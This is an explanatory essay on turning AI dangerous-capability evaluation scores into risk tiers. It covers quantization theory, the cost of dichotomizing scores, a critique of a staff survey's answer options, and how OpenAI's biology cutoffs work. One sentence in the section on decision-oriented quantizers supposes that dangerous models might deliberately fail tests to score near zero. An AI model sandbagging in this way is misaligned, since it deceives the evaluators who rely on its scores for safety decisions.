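Ten models is a very small sample. With more models, the fitted boundary would settle down if their scores were independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The statistician David Pollard proved that the representative values fitted to a sample approach the best ones for the whole population as the sample grows. *Convergence rate of optimal quantization grids and application to empirical measure* (2018) gives a proof. For any fixed quantizer, the error measured on the sample approaches the true error. The fitted quantizer does at least as well on the sample as any fixed quantizer, including the best one for the population, so in the limit it cannot do worse than the best one.

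The theorem does not specify how large the sample must be. Linder, Lugosi and Zeger (1994) addressed this in *Rates of Convergence in the Source Coding Theorem*. They showed that if the scores lie in a bounded range, as percentages do, the fitted quantizer's excess error over the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n), where n is the number of scores. Later work improved this rate to 1/√n and proved that no faster rate can be guaranteed for all bounded distributions. At that rate, halving the excess error takes four times as many scores.

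Boundaries are easier to fit when the clusters are well separated. *Quantization/clustering* (2018) proves a rate of 1/n when few scores lie near the boundaries. In that case, the boundaries fall in the same gaps for nearly every sample, and only the cluster means remain to be estimated. The smallest cluster limits the accuracy because its mean is estimated from the fewest scores. For dangerous capabilities, the smallest cluster may well be the handful of models at the top.

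These rates describe the squared error, which barely changes near the best boundary even when many labels do. Consider the earlier population, with normally distributed scores around 50% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. By a standard large-sample approximation, a two-level boundary fitted to n independent models has a standard deviation of about 1.66/√n times that of the scores, or about 4.5 percentage points for thirty models. If a developer's sample put the boundary at 54.5%, the squared error would be less than 6% above the minimum, but only 38% of the population would be in the upper tier instead of 50%. Nearly a quarter of the models that scored above 50% would get the lower label because of sampling chance.

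AI models are also not independent draws, because developers release them in families that share training data and methods, often in several sizes, and offer each one with several settings for how long it reasons. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) had language models grade programming assignments and found that GPT-5 and its two smaller versions formed one cluster of grading styles, while two Claude models formed another. One would expect this pattern from shared training, though it had exceptions, and grading style is very different from skill at virology.

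A score shared by five models gets five times the weight in a least-squares fit. If the developer of the model at 74 in the ten-model example released four more versions that also scored 74, the best boundary would move from 34.6 to 45.9, and the models at 40 and 44 would drop a tier. Removing duplicates helps, but someone then has to decide how different two models must be to count separately.

Relatedness among models also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose thirty models come from six families of five, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8. The usual formula for clustered samples divides thirty by 1 + 4 × 0.8, so for estimating the average score, the thirty models are worth about seven independent ones.

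Independence is a stronger assumption than the theory needs. Linder proved consistency for a type of quantizer with variable-length labels, assuming only that the data are stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the distribution stays the same over time, and ergodic means that one long run of data is representative of it. Scores from families of related models could perhaps meet this condition in the very long run, but not if they keep rising, because then they are not stationary.

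### When the population keeps moving

Signal engineers had the same problem with speech and pictures. Noll and Zelinski (1976) studied quantizers that don't match a signal because its statistics are unknown or change over time. Gray and Davisson (1975), in *Quantizer Mismatch*, found a limit on how much a mismatch can matter.

Their limit uses the distance between the old and new distributions, which for squared error works as follows. Pair every score in the old population with one in the new, in the way that makes the differences as small as possible, and let W be the root-mean-square difference between the paired scores. A new score x with an old partner y is no further from its nearest representative than |x − y| plus the distance from y to y's representative. Averaging over all the pairs gives

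√D(new) ≤ √D(old) + W,

where both errors are for the same, unchanged quantizer. If the two populations are close, any quantizer performs nearly the same on both.

The quantizer fitted to the ten models has a root-mean-square error of 10.1 points on their scores. The distance W between the ten scores and the fifteen is 20.8, so the same quantizer's error on the fifteen can be at most 30.9, and it is actually 18.6. Most of the increase comes from the upper tier's outdated representative value, which is still 55.2 although the five new models average 84. Updating that value to 69.6 and leaving the boundary at 34.6 removes about 65% of the error that refitting the whole quantizer would remove. Moving the boundary removes the rest.

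A risk tier has no representative score that could become outdated, so most of the loss that the mismatch theory describes in this example does not occur. The remaining 35% is the descriptive accuracy gained by relabelling three models.

Gray and Linder (2003), in *Mismatch in High-Rate Entropy-Constrained Vector Quantization*, show that the loss approaches the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This is an exact figure rather than a bound, but it applies to quantizers with very many levels and labels of varying length, so it is of little use for a scheme with three tiers.

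Engineers usually deal with drift by making the quantizer adaptive. One common design widens its ranges after a sample falls in an outer one and narrows them after a sample falls in an inner one, so the ranges become wide for loud speech and narrow for quiet speech. The receiver gets the same sequence of labels and makes the same adjustments, so it can always convert a label to the voltage it stands for.

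Refitting tier boundaries every six months would be a slow version of this, but few readers of a risk label would keep track of the adjustments. "High" would refer to different scores from one release to the next, so a hospital, insurer or regulator that recorded only the word could not compare the two releases. If every new generation scored ten points higher than the last and replaced it completely, the refitted boundary would also rise by ten points each time, and the share of models in the top tier would stay the same however dangerous the field became.

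### Where following the field is the aim

The best case for fitted boundaries comes from banks' decades of experience grouping scores into tiers. A bank gives each borrower a continuous credit score and then sorts borrowers into rating grades. *A new approach to rating scale definition with quantum-inspired optimization* (2026) defines a rating scale as a division of borrowers, ordered by score, into a fixed number of groups, subject to rules from managers and regulators. Apart from those rules, dividing a sorted list of models is the same problem.

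Under European banking rules, a lender may set the default probability of each grade to the grade's average observed one-year default rate, which is then used to calculate how much capital the bank must hold. Because this average represents every borrower in the grade, the spread of borrowers around it introduces error into the capital figure. *Heuristics for clustering risk ranking scores into risk grades* (2024) describes the trade-off in choosing the number of grades. Too few grades hide differences in risk and can understate it for the worst borrowers, while too many give unstable default rates that fail later checks.

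Plain least squares has not done especially well even for grouping borrowers by credit risk. Lyra, Paha and colleagues (2009) grouped borrowers under the international Basel II rules and found that a search method designed to respect those constraints outperformed k-means, which minimizes squared error. Krink, Paterlini and Resti (2008) compared bucketing methods on about 100,000 European companies, far more cases than any AI evaluator has, and also examined whether the methods' performance persisted over time.

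The choice between norms and criteria also comes up in banking. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* describes two ways to map scores to grades. A bank can set an intended default probability for each grade, which is a criterion, or fix the share of good borrowers in each grade, which is a norm. A bank might prefer fixed shares to avoid mass downgrades in a recession, but a grade then corresponds to a higher chance of default in bad years than in good ones. Under guidance from the CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, lenders should spread borrowers across most grades and redraw the grades if necessary. Lenders can do this because they see defaults every year and can recalculate what each grade means, whereas AI developers have no comparable yearly count of catastrophes.

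Maps are closer to pure description, since no safeguard or loan depends on a county's colour. Axis Maps' *Data Classification* calls natural breaks a kind of "optimal" classification but warns that it gives every dataset its own classes, which is a drawback for a series of maps of 1980, 1990 and 2000. In *Evaluation of methods for classifying epidemiological data on choropleth maps in series* (2002), 56 subjects answered questions about nine series of US mortality maps, drawn using seven classification methods. Natural breaks produced answers less than 70% as accurate as quantiles, which put equal numbers of places in each class. Using the same class boundaries across a series improved comparisons between maps by about 28%. Minimizing squared error evidently does not guarantee that people will read the result well, and keeping the same boundaries has value even when the only purpose is description.

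For AI models, the most natural use of fitted boundaries is to summarize a long list. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran k-means and two other clustering methods on 409 model configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. All three methods selected two groups. In one solution, the larger group had 302 configurations, a median release date of September 2025 and an average of 13.7 on a general intelligence index. The smaller had 107, a median release date of March 2026 and an average of 37.1. This is a useful summary of how fast the field moved in half a year, but a tier fitted to such data would mostly reflect how new a model is. A further check for the right number of groups kept favouring more of them, so the split may be a convenient division of a continuum.

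Groups are less reliable when the list of models is short. *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing* (2025) sorted eleven language models into three clusters of one, six and four, and reported highly significant differences between the clusters in usefulness and accuracy. The clustering had used those two ratings, among others, so large differences were expected, and the usual test overstates their significance. A single overall score can also hide the risk that matters. *DeepSight* (2026) found a "clear tiered distribution" in the overall safety scores of 14 models, yet DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on one of the nine risk dimensions and last on two others.

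Least-squares grouping is most useful for designing the tests themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, collected about 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 outside models and used a variance-minimizing method to group tests that ranked those models similarly. The developers could then follow a few averages instead of many separate results.

Choosing the difficulty of test questions is almost exactly Lloyd's problem. A question is most informative about a model that has about an even chance of answering it correctly, so an evaluator limited to a few sets of questions wants each model's ability to be close to the difficulty of at least one set. If ability and difficulty share the scale of the ten-model example, three sets at the cluster means of 14, 44 and 72 would put every model within four points of a set. When the five newer models are added, the top set should move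 up to 80.6. The shift is desirable here because the difficulty of the questions has to match the ability of the models being tested.

The same grouping can help find a criterion-referenced cutoff. Laboratory trials of whether a model helps novices are slow and expensive, so a developer can run only a few. Testing one model from each cluster, such as those scoring 14, 44 and 74, covers the score range far better than testing the three newest releases. If the model at 14 gives novices no real help and the one at 44 does, the danger begins somewhere between those scores, and the next trial should use the model at 18 or 40.

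## When a fixed cutoff loses information and when it loses none

### Three measures of loss

In the ten-model example, adding five new releases moved the fitted boundary from 34.6 to 52.9, and three older models dropped a tier. Whether this does harm depends on what people use the label for. Three common measures of the information lost when a label replaces a score can rank the same boundaries differently.

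Squared error, which the Lloyd-Max quantizer minimizes, depends only on the scores. Mutual information also requires some fact that the label should help to predict, such as whether a model is dangerous. Call that fact X and the label Z. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X before anyone sees the label, in bits. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

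which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has seen the label. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

Decision loss takes costs into account as well. Let c(a, s) be the expected cost of taking action a with a model that scores s. Someone who sees the score can choose the cheapest action for each model, while someone who sees only the label must choose one action for the whole tier. The decision loss is the difference between their average costs:

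decision loss = E[ minₐ E[c(a, S) | Z] ] − E[ minₐ c(a, S) ],

where S is the score, E is an average over models and minₐ picks the cheapest action.

Suppose that safeguards cost 1 per model, and that releasing a model without them costs 5 if the model scores 45 or more and nothing otherwise. Three of the ten original models, at 48, 70 and 74, need safeguards, so the lowest possible total cost is 3. The table shows the total squared error and total decision loss for three boundaries on these ten models.

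| Boundary | Squared error | Mutual information with danger | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.6 | 1,020.8 | 0.40 bits | 2 |
| 45 | 1,560.0 | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| 52.9 | 1,767.5 | 0.45 bits | 4 |

With the boundary at 34.6, the models at 40 and 44 get safeguards they don't need, for an extra loss of 2. With the boundary at 52.9, the model at 48 is released without safeguards, for a loss of 5 instead of the 1 it would have incurred with them. Protecting the whole lower tier would not help, because safeguards for its eight models would bring a loss of 8. The five newer models all score at least 80, so they get safeguards under any of the three boundaries and leave the last column unchanged. A cutoff at 45 therefore causes no extra loss before or after the newer models appear, while refitting the boundary doubles the extra loss from 2 to 4.

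Mutual information also favours 45, but it reverses the order of the other two boundaries. With three dangerous models out of ten, the initial uncertainty is 0.88 bits. The boundary at 34.6 leaves no doubt about the lower tier but a lot about the upper one, where three of the five models are dangerous. The boundary at 52.9 leaves one dangerous model among eight in the lower tier. This is less uncertainty on average, but it can lead to a worse mistake. Entropy treats both kinds of mistake alike, even though one is five times as bad as the other. Mutual information matches the benefit of a label exactly for one special task, in which someone states a probability of danger and is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer.

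### The cost of splitting a scale in two

With normally distributed scores, the two-level Lloyd-Max label keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. Statisticians know the same result as the loss from dichotomizing, or splitting a continuous variable into "high" and "low". Suppose a score X and an outcome Y are both normally distributed and have a correlation of r. In standard units, Y then equals r times X plus noise unrelated to X. The label is related to Y only through X, so its correlation with Y is r times its correlation with X, which is 0.798 for a split at the median. The label therefore explains 0.798², or 0.637, times as much of the variation in Y as the full score does.

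The psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) that a study with 80 cases and a true correlation of 0.30 has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. Splitting one variable at its mean reduces that chance to 57%, the same as using the full scores from only 50 cases. The split therefore has the same effect on power as discarding 30 of the 80 cases, or about 38%.

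An AI evaluator could easily lose information by splitting scores at the median. Suppose the evaluator wants to use models' virology scores to predict how much each model helps novices in laboratory trials. If the evaluator replaces the scores with "above the median" and "below the median" before the analysis, every eight trials provide only about as much evidence as five would have with the original scores.

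A split loses more information the further it is from the mean. If a share p of cases lies above the cutoff and h is the height of the normal curve there, the label keeps h²/(p(1 − p)) of the variance. Cohen gives 58% for a cutoff half a standard deviation from the mean, 44% at one standard deviation and 27% at one and a half. The boundary of a tier for dangerous models may well be high on the scale. With a cutoff one and a half standard deviations above the mean, about 7% of models get the upper label, and an analyst who has only the labels has lost almost three quarters of the variance in the scores. Splitting the outcome too, such as by recording each novice's work only as a success or a failure, loses still more. Splitting both variables at the mean leaves 40% of the explained variance, which is like discarding 60% of the cases.

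Medical statisticians have made the same complaint. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, put the efficiency of a median split at 65% for a normally distributed predictor and 48% for an exponentially distributed one, which has a long upper tail. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, report that in a model of survival with the liver disease primary biliary cirrhosis, using the full range of bilirubin (a substance in the blood that rises when the liver fails) explained 31% more of the variability than splitting it at the median. They add that the loss with four or five groups can be quite small, which agrees with the Lloyd-Max results for a normal distribution, where four levels keep 88% of the variance.

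Splitting scores into two groups adds a rounding error to whatever measurement error was already there. For this reason, Cohen calls it a misconception to defend two groups, as some researchers do, on the grounds that a crude measurement doesn't justify a fine scale. That defense could sound persuasive for AI evaluations, because their scores depend on prompts, tools and the choice of questions. Royston and his co-authors also reject the idea that splitting makes an imprecise measurement more reliable, since it lowers the correlation with the true values.

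These authors are all concerned with research, which aims to find out how one thing varies with another. But Royston and colleagues describe two classes, such as "treat" and "do not treat", as "necessary and sensible" in the clinic. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, also says that categories are needed for decisions but not for statistical analysis. A developer who must either protect a model or release it as it is faces a decision like the doctor's, and a two-way split can be perfect for making it.

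### When a label is as good as the score

Let p(s) be the chance that a model with score s is dangerous. Safeguards still cost 1, and releasing a dangerous model without them still costs 5. Releasing a model without safeguards has an expected cost of 5p(s), so safeguards have the lower expected cost when p(s) is above 1/5. In general, if safeguards cost C and releasing a dangerous model without them costs L, safeguards are the better choice when p(s) is above C/L. The table applies this rule to four equally common bands of scores.

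| Score band | Chance of danger | Expected cost of release | Cost of safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2% | 0.10 | 1 | release |
| Second | 10% | 0.50 | 1 | release |
| Third | 30% | 1.50 | 1 | safeguards |
| Highest | 90% | 4.50 | 1 | safeguards |

With a cutoff between the second and third bands, someone who sees only the label makes the same choice for every model as someone who sees the band, so the decision loss is zero. The label still loses a good deal by the other measures. The bands give 0.42 bits of information about danger and the label gives only 0.27, so more than a third of the information is lost, though the lost part is irrelevant to this decision.

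The same rule has a standard form in detection theory, which Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, give as a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. This is how many times more common a score is among dangerous models than among harmless ones. Safeguards are worthwhile when

likelihood ratio > (share of harmless models / share of dangerous models) × (extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss).

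Here 33% of all models are dangerous. A false alarm adds 1 to the loss from the right choice, and a miss adds 4 by raising the loss from 1 to 5. The likelihood-ratio cutoff for safeguards is therefore (0.67 / 0.33) × (1/4), or about 0.51. Scores in the third band are slightly more typical of harmless models, with a likelihood ratio of 0.87, but models in that band still get safeguards because a miss adds four times as much loss as a false alarm.

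The argument extends to any number of actions. At each score in an interval, the loss from any action a is at least the loss from the best action for that score. The average loss from using a throughout the interval is therefore at least the average loss from choosing the best action score by score. The two averages are equal only if a is a best action at every score that occurs in the interval, because a can't make up for a larger loss at one score by beating the best action at another. A label therefore has zero decision loss, meaning that acting on the label does as well on average as acting on the exact score, exactly when each interval has an action that is best for every score that occurs in it.

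Boundaries therefore belong wherever the best action changes. If a developer has three packages of safeguards and the best one changes at 45 and again at 70, a label with boundaries at 45 and 70 loses no information needed to choose between them. Adding a boundary at 30 makes no difference to the choice. Leaving out the boundary at 70 causes a loss if the merged tier includes models that score on both sides of 70.

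The condition doesn't depend on how common each score is. The point where the best action changes therefore moves only if p(s) or the costs change, whereas a fitted boundary can move when the distribution of scores changes. This is why the cutoff at 45 was right for both ten models and fifteen.

A label can keep all the information needed for one decision and still be a poor basis for others. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone with the first source could imitate the second by adding noise or discarding detail. Anyone can derive the label from the score, so the score is always at least as good. For decisions that depend on whether a model is dangerous, the label is equally good in every case only if all the scores within each interval imply the same chance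 of danger. The four bands don't meet this condition, because models with a 2% chance and a 10% chance share a label. The ten-model example meets it with a cutoff at 45, where the chance of danger jumps from zero to 100%, but real capabilities are unlikely to produce such a sharp change.

### Where a well-placed cutoff still fails

People with different costs need different cutoffs. Suppose a second company also pays 1 for safeguards but would lose only 2 by releasing a dangerous model without them. Its best choice changes at a 50% chance of danger, which falls inside the upper tier of the four-band example. Releasing a third-band model without safeguards would have an expected cost of only 0.60. But from the label, the company knows only that 60% of upper-tier models are dangerous, so release appears to cost 1.20. It therefore pays 1 for safeguards, which is 0.40 more than the expected cost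 of releasing the third-band model without them.

Limited resources cause trouble even when the losses are the same. *Task-Sufficient Contraction* (2026), a paper on what information one machine should pass to another, notes that two situations can share a best action but differ in the losses from the other actions. Suppose a developer has one model in the third band and one in the highest. Both need safeguards, but the staff can prepare only one set this month. The expected loss from leaving a model unprotected is 1.50 for the first and 4.50 for the second. If both models have the same label, the developer has to choose between them at random.

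A label that is adequate by itself can still lead to a worse choice when it is combined with other evidence. Suppose expert testers report a result that is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, whatever its score. For a model in the second band, this raises the chance of danger from 10% to 25%, which is above the 20% cutoff for requiring safeguards. A panel that sees only the lower label has to start from that tier's average of 6%. The testers' result raises this to only 16%, so the panel releases the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group avoids this problem because it sees the full results.

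For forecasting, the distance to the cutoff matters as much as the side. If three successive models score 21, 32 and 43 and the cutoff is 45, all three get the lower label. The next model will probably cross the cutoff, but a forecaster who sees only the labels can't tell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar case in which the models are already above the line. All of the company's models beat the human experts' 22.1% on a multiple-choice virology test, so "above the experts" no longer distinguishes them. The report still gives their scores, including 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and explains that it includes this figure to measure the trend.

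The last difficulty arises when a developer changes the cutoff. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts used Claude to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had regarded an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal of rising capability. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered this cutoff to 1.8 after further analysis and expert advice. The groups using Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 averaged 8.4, 5.6 and 6.6 failures, under somewhat different time limits.

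Labels alone would have been enough for this revision, because any average above 4.5 is also above 1.8. If Anthropic had instead raised the line to 6, Opus 4.5 would have been on the worrying side and Opus 4.6 on the other. Both would have had the same old label, so only the recorded averages could have distinguished them. A developer can avoid all of these losses by keeping the score next to the label, which takes almost no extra effort.

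### Quantizers built for decisions

The conflict between description and decision arises in signal detection, where a receiver has to decide whether a faint signal is present using measurements that it can store only coarsely. A Lloyd-Max quantizer reproduces the measurements as faithfully as possible, including the noise. In *Applications of Ali-Silvey Distance Measures in the Design of Generalized Quantizers* (1977), Poor and Thomas instead chose levels that keep the distribution of measurements with the signal apart from the distribution without it. They measured the separation with Ali-Silvey distances, which are averages of a function of the likelihood ratio.

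In the same year, Saleem Kassam showed that Lloyd's approach still works for detecting weak signals if the engineer first converts each measurement into the number an ideal detector would use, then finds the least-squares levels for those numbers. When the noise is far from normally distributed, the resulting quantizer can be considerably better for detection than an ordinary Lloyd-Max quantizer.

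John Tsitsiklis showed in 1993 that, for a wide range of detection criteria, some best quantizer divides the likelihood ratio into intervals. This amounts to dividing the score into intervals only if the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score. Nguyen and Nguyen, in *On Binary Quantizer For Maximizing Mutual Information*, prove a similar result for two labels. A single threshold can maximize mutual information if the ratio steadily rises or falls, but other cases may need several thresholds. Suppose some dangerous models fail a test on purpose and score close to zero. A score of 2% might then be more alarming than one of 20%, and the best warning label would cover both ends of the scale.

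Kurkoski and Yagi (2011), in *Quantization of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels*, use this structure to find the best boundaries exactly. They assign M possible measurements of a yes-or-no fact to K labels so that the labels keep as much mutual information with the fact as possible. When the measurements are sorted by likelihood ratio, at least one best assignment gives each label an unbroken run of them. Dynamic programming then finds the boundaries in a number of steps that grows at most with the cube of M. For 100 possible scores and three labels, that is on the order of a million steps, compared with about 5 × 10^47 possible assignments.

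They also proved that randomizing the labels never preserves more information. One of their examples has three possible results, "no", "yes" and "unclear", and only two labels. Giving each label to half of the unclear results preserves less information than giving them all the same label. This supports a fixed rule for inconclusive evaluations, but mutual information gives no reason to prefer the cautious label, so that reason has to come from the consequences of each kind of error.

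The exact method for finite lists of scores can minimize decision loss instead of squared error. In the recursion Eₖ(m), C(j, m) was the squared error of putting the j-th to the m-th scores in one group. It now becomes the lowest total loss possible when all those models are treated the same way, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. For the ten models and two tiers, the method puts the boundary between the models scoring 44 and 48, with a total loss of 3.

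#### Labels that later evidence will supplement

Varshney and Varshney studied a problem even closer to that of risk tiers. In their example, a referee with an imperfect view has to decide whether a player committed a foul. Some players foul more often than others, so the referee would make better calls by taking each player's record into account. But a referee can't remember a separate rate for everyone, and so sorts the players into a few levels of dirtiness. The level supplies a starting probability, which the referee combines with what they saw on the pitch to make the call. A risk label can likewise give a panel a starting probability to combine with the results of the expert testing it commissions.

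If the referee treats a player as having foul rate a when the true rate is p, some calls will be worse than they should be. The average extra cost of those calls is the Bayes risk error, and Varshney and Varshney rebuilt Lloyd's two conditions with it in place of squared error:

- A boundary lies at the probability for which the two neighbouring representatives lead to equal expected costs.
- A representative is the probability that gives the lowest average cost for its whole interval when the referee acts on it.

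Alternating between the two conditions leads to a local optimum, as in Lloyd's procedure, provided the distribution of rates is well behaved. The paper suggests repeating the process from many starting points to look for the global optimum.

Suppose two tiers have representative danger probabilities of 10% and 60%, and a false alarm adds a loss of 1 and a miss adds a loss of 4, as before. A further test will follow, and its results are normally distributed, averaging two standard deviations higher for dangerous models than for harmless ones. With a starting probability of 10%, the panel requires strong evidence of danger from the further test, so it misses 28% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 8% of harmless ones. With a starting probability of 60%, it misses only 3% but raises a false alarm for 46%. The boundary should be at about 28%, the true probability of danger at which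 the two policies have the same expected loss. Squared error would put it at the midpoint, 35%. Without a further test, the boundary would be at 20%, as found earlier. The further test justifies a somewhat higher boundary because it gives the panel another chance to catch dangerous models.

This design minimizes an average, so it can work poorly for a few unusual models in a tier. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) develops a version in which the decision maker knows only the group and guards against the worst case within it. This may suit a regulator who wants a tier's safeguards to work for every model in it, but the average loss is higher.

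#### Where squared error is the right measure

Recent work on communications calls the wider approach goal-oriented quantization, which the survey *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) defines as quantization designed for some task other than reproducing the input. Lloyd-Max still applies in some cases. *Task-Oriented Quantization for Quadratic Scheduling* (2026) finds that least-squares quantization of the best action is exactly right if the cost grows with the square of the distance from that action, at the same rate in every direction.

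Suppose the safeguard is a number of hours of expert review. The seven models scoring 44 or below need none, while those scoring 48, 70 and 74 need 20, 22 and 24 hours. If the loss from a wrong amount grows with the square of the excess or shortfall, the best single amount for a tier is the mean of what its models need, and the decision loss is proportional to the squared error in hours. Lloyd-Max applied to the hours puts the boundary at 11 hours, which separates the model scoring 44 from the one scoring 48. Applied to the scores, it put the boundary at a score of 34.6. For this purpose, the scores were the wrong quantity to quantize. Squared error still treats too much review as being as bad as too little.

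All of the decision-based methods require an estimate of how danger or the best action varies with the score, and AI developers have little data on that. Medical researchers have far more data, but they still get poor results when they choose the cutoff that best separates the outcomes. Royston and colleagues cite a review that found 19 different cutoffs in the literature for one breast cancer marker, the fraction of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. They also analysed 207 patients with liver disease, of whom 105 died. The age cutoff that best predicted death was 45 when they considered age alone and 65 when they adjusted for treatment and three other factors.

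With the cutoff of 65, older patients appeared to die at 4.2 times the rate of younger ones. Choosing the cutoff on one half of the patients and applying it to the other half gave a typical figure of 1.8. Searching through many cutoffs for the most significant result also raises the chance of a false positive from the usual 5% to between 25% and 50%. A developer with only a few laboratory trials would do better to decide first how serious each kind of misclassification would be, then estimate how risk rises with the score as a smooth curve, and use that curve to set the cutoff.

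### A survey whose lowest answer was "under 50%"

A cutoff in a survey question can lose information before anyone has a score. In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was more than a 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

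Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely with the improvements, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five to clarify their views and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The *Risk Report* then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It also judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be "very low".

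METR examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR points out that someone who picked it might have had any probability from 0% to 50% in mind. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have produced the same results as fifteen who each put it at 45%.

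The no-loss condition explains why the same form can be adequate for one question but not for another. If Anthropic had wanted to know only whether its staff considered the replacement more likely than not, the boundary at 50% would have been in the right place. But a claim of very low risk depends on differences between probabilities far below 50%. Suppose that being unprepared for a model with this ability would be 100 times as bad as preparing for it. The best action then changes at a probability of 1%, so the answer "under 50%" doesn't show which action is best.

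METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. The first change would put a boundary at 1%, where the best action changes in the hundredfold case. The second would help readers however they weigh the downsides of each action, and Anthropic could still group the answers afterwards.

The form reduced each person's view to one of a few options, and the summary then reduced all the replies to a single verdict with the phrase "none of the participants". That wording was also slightly wrong, because one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. METR suggested reporting that one participant had not answered directly and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

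METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research, not on the survey. Finer answer options alone would not have persuaded METR to rely on the survey, because its earlier experiments on software developers had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work. It also criticized the small sample and the framing of the survey, which asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. A staff member who writes "0.5%" may be no better informed than one who ticks "under 50%", but a reader can at least compare the number with the claim it is supposed to support.

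## How developers turn evaluation scores into labels

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two risk labels, High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company chose the biology label by comparing test scores with numerical cutoffs, and the cybersecurity label by judging whether the model met a written description.

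### Four tests for the High label in biology

The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices who want to create a known threat. OpenAI suspects that one of their main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which scientists learn through practice and rarely write down. Four tests therefore measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work. In the table, the refusal-adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper estimate of the model's ability.

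| Test | Cutoff | Where the cutoff came from | Astra's raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | consensus answers of experts | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

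An expert at the 80th percentile scores higher than about four fifths of the group. The virologists averaged 22.1% on the first test, and the one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this up to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Because the groups are so small, estimates of the percentile are somewhat uncertain.

The cutoff for tacit knowledge is also 80, but it is a score, not a percentile. OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each of the 60 questions, and 80% of those answers were right. A group's most common answer tends to be better than a typical member's, so a model that scores 80% probably outperforms most of the individual experts.

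A test with a low cutoff can still be hard. Each virology question offers between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. There are 16 possible selections with four statements and 1,024 with ten, so guessing earns almost nothing. Guessing would earn about 25% on the tacit-knowledge test, which has four answer choices per question.

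ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both test whether a model can explain why an experiment failed. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about serious errors in well-known published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about subtler errors in procedures that are not available online. Astra's raw scores on them differ by only seven percentage points. It scores above the TroubleshootingBench cutoff but below the ProtocolQA cutoff mainly because the experts found TroubleshootingBench much harder, which put its cutoff almost 18 points lower.

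All these cutoffs compare the model with experts, although the capability threshold is about novices. The argument linking the two is that a model better at troubleshooting than most experts could act as an expert adviser. That is plausible, but the novice still has to describe the problem properly, understand the advice and carry it out by hand. Nothing ties the 80th percentile to the point at which novices start to succeed. Educational testers would call these cutoffs norm-referenced, though the norm is a fixed group of scientists, so the cutoffs don't change when better models appear.

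Trials with novices would test the connection directly. Alongside the four tests, OpenAI considers earlier wet-lab uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's laboratory work. It says more such studies may eventually change its conclusion about Astra.

### How three out of four became High

Astra's raw scores are above the cutoff on two of the four tests. The refusal adjustment raises its tacit-knowledge score from 38 to 54 out of 60, which puts it above the cutoff on a third. OpenAI uses the adjusted scores because it trains its models to refuse some of these questions, so a raw score can understate what a model knows. It counted three of the four scores as above their cutoffs and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High.

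Two other models in the same family received the High label with fewer crossings, so the label does not appear to follow a majority rule, although this result would fit one. Later in September, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper to run.

| Test | Cutoff | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
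| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |
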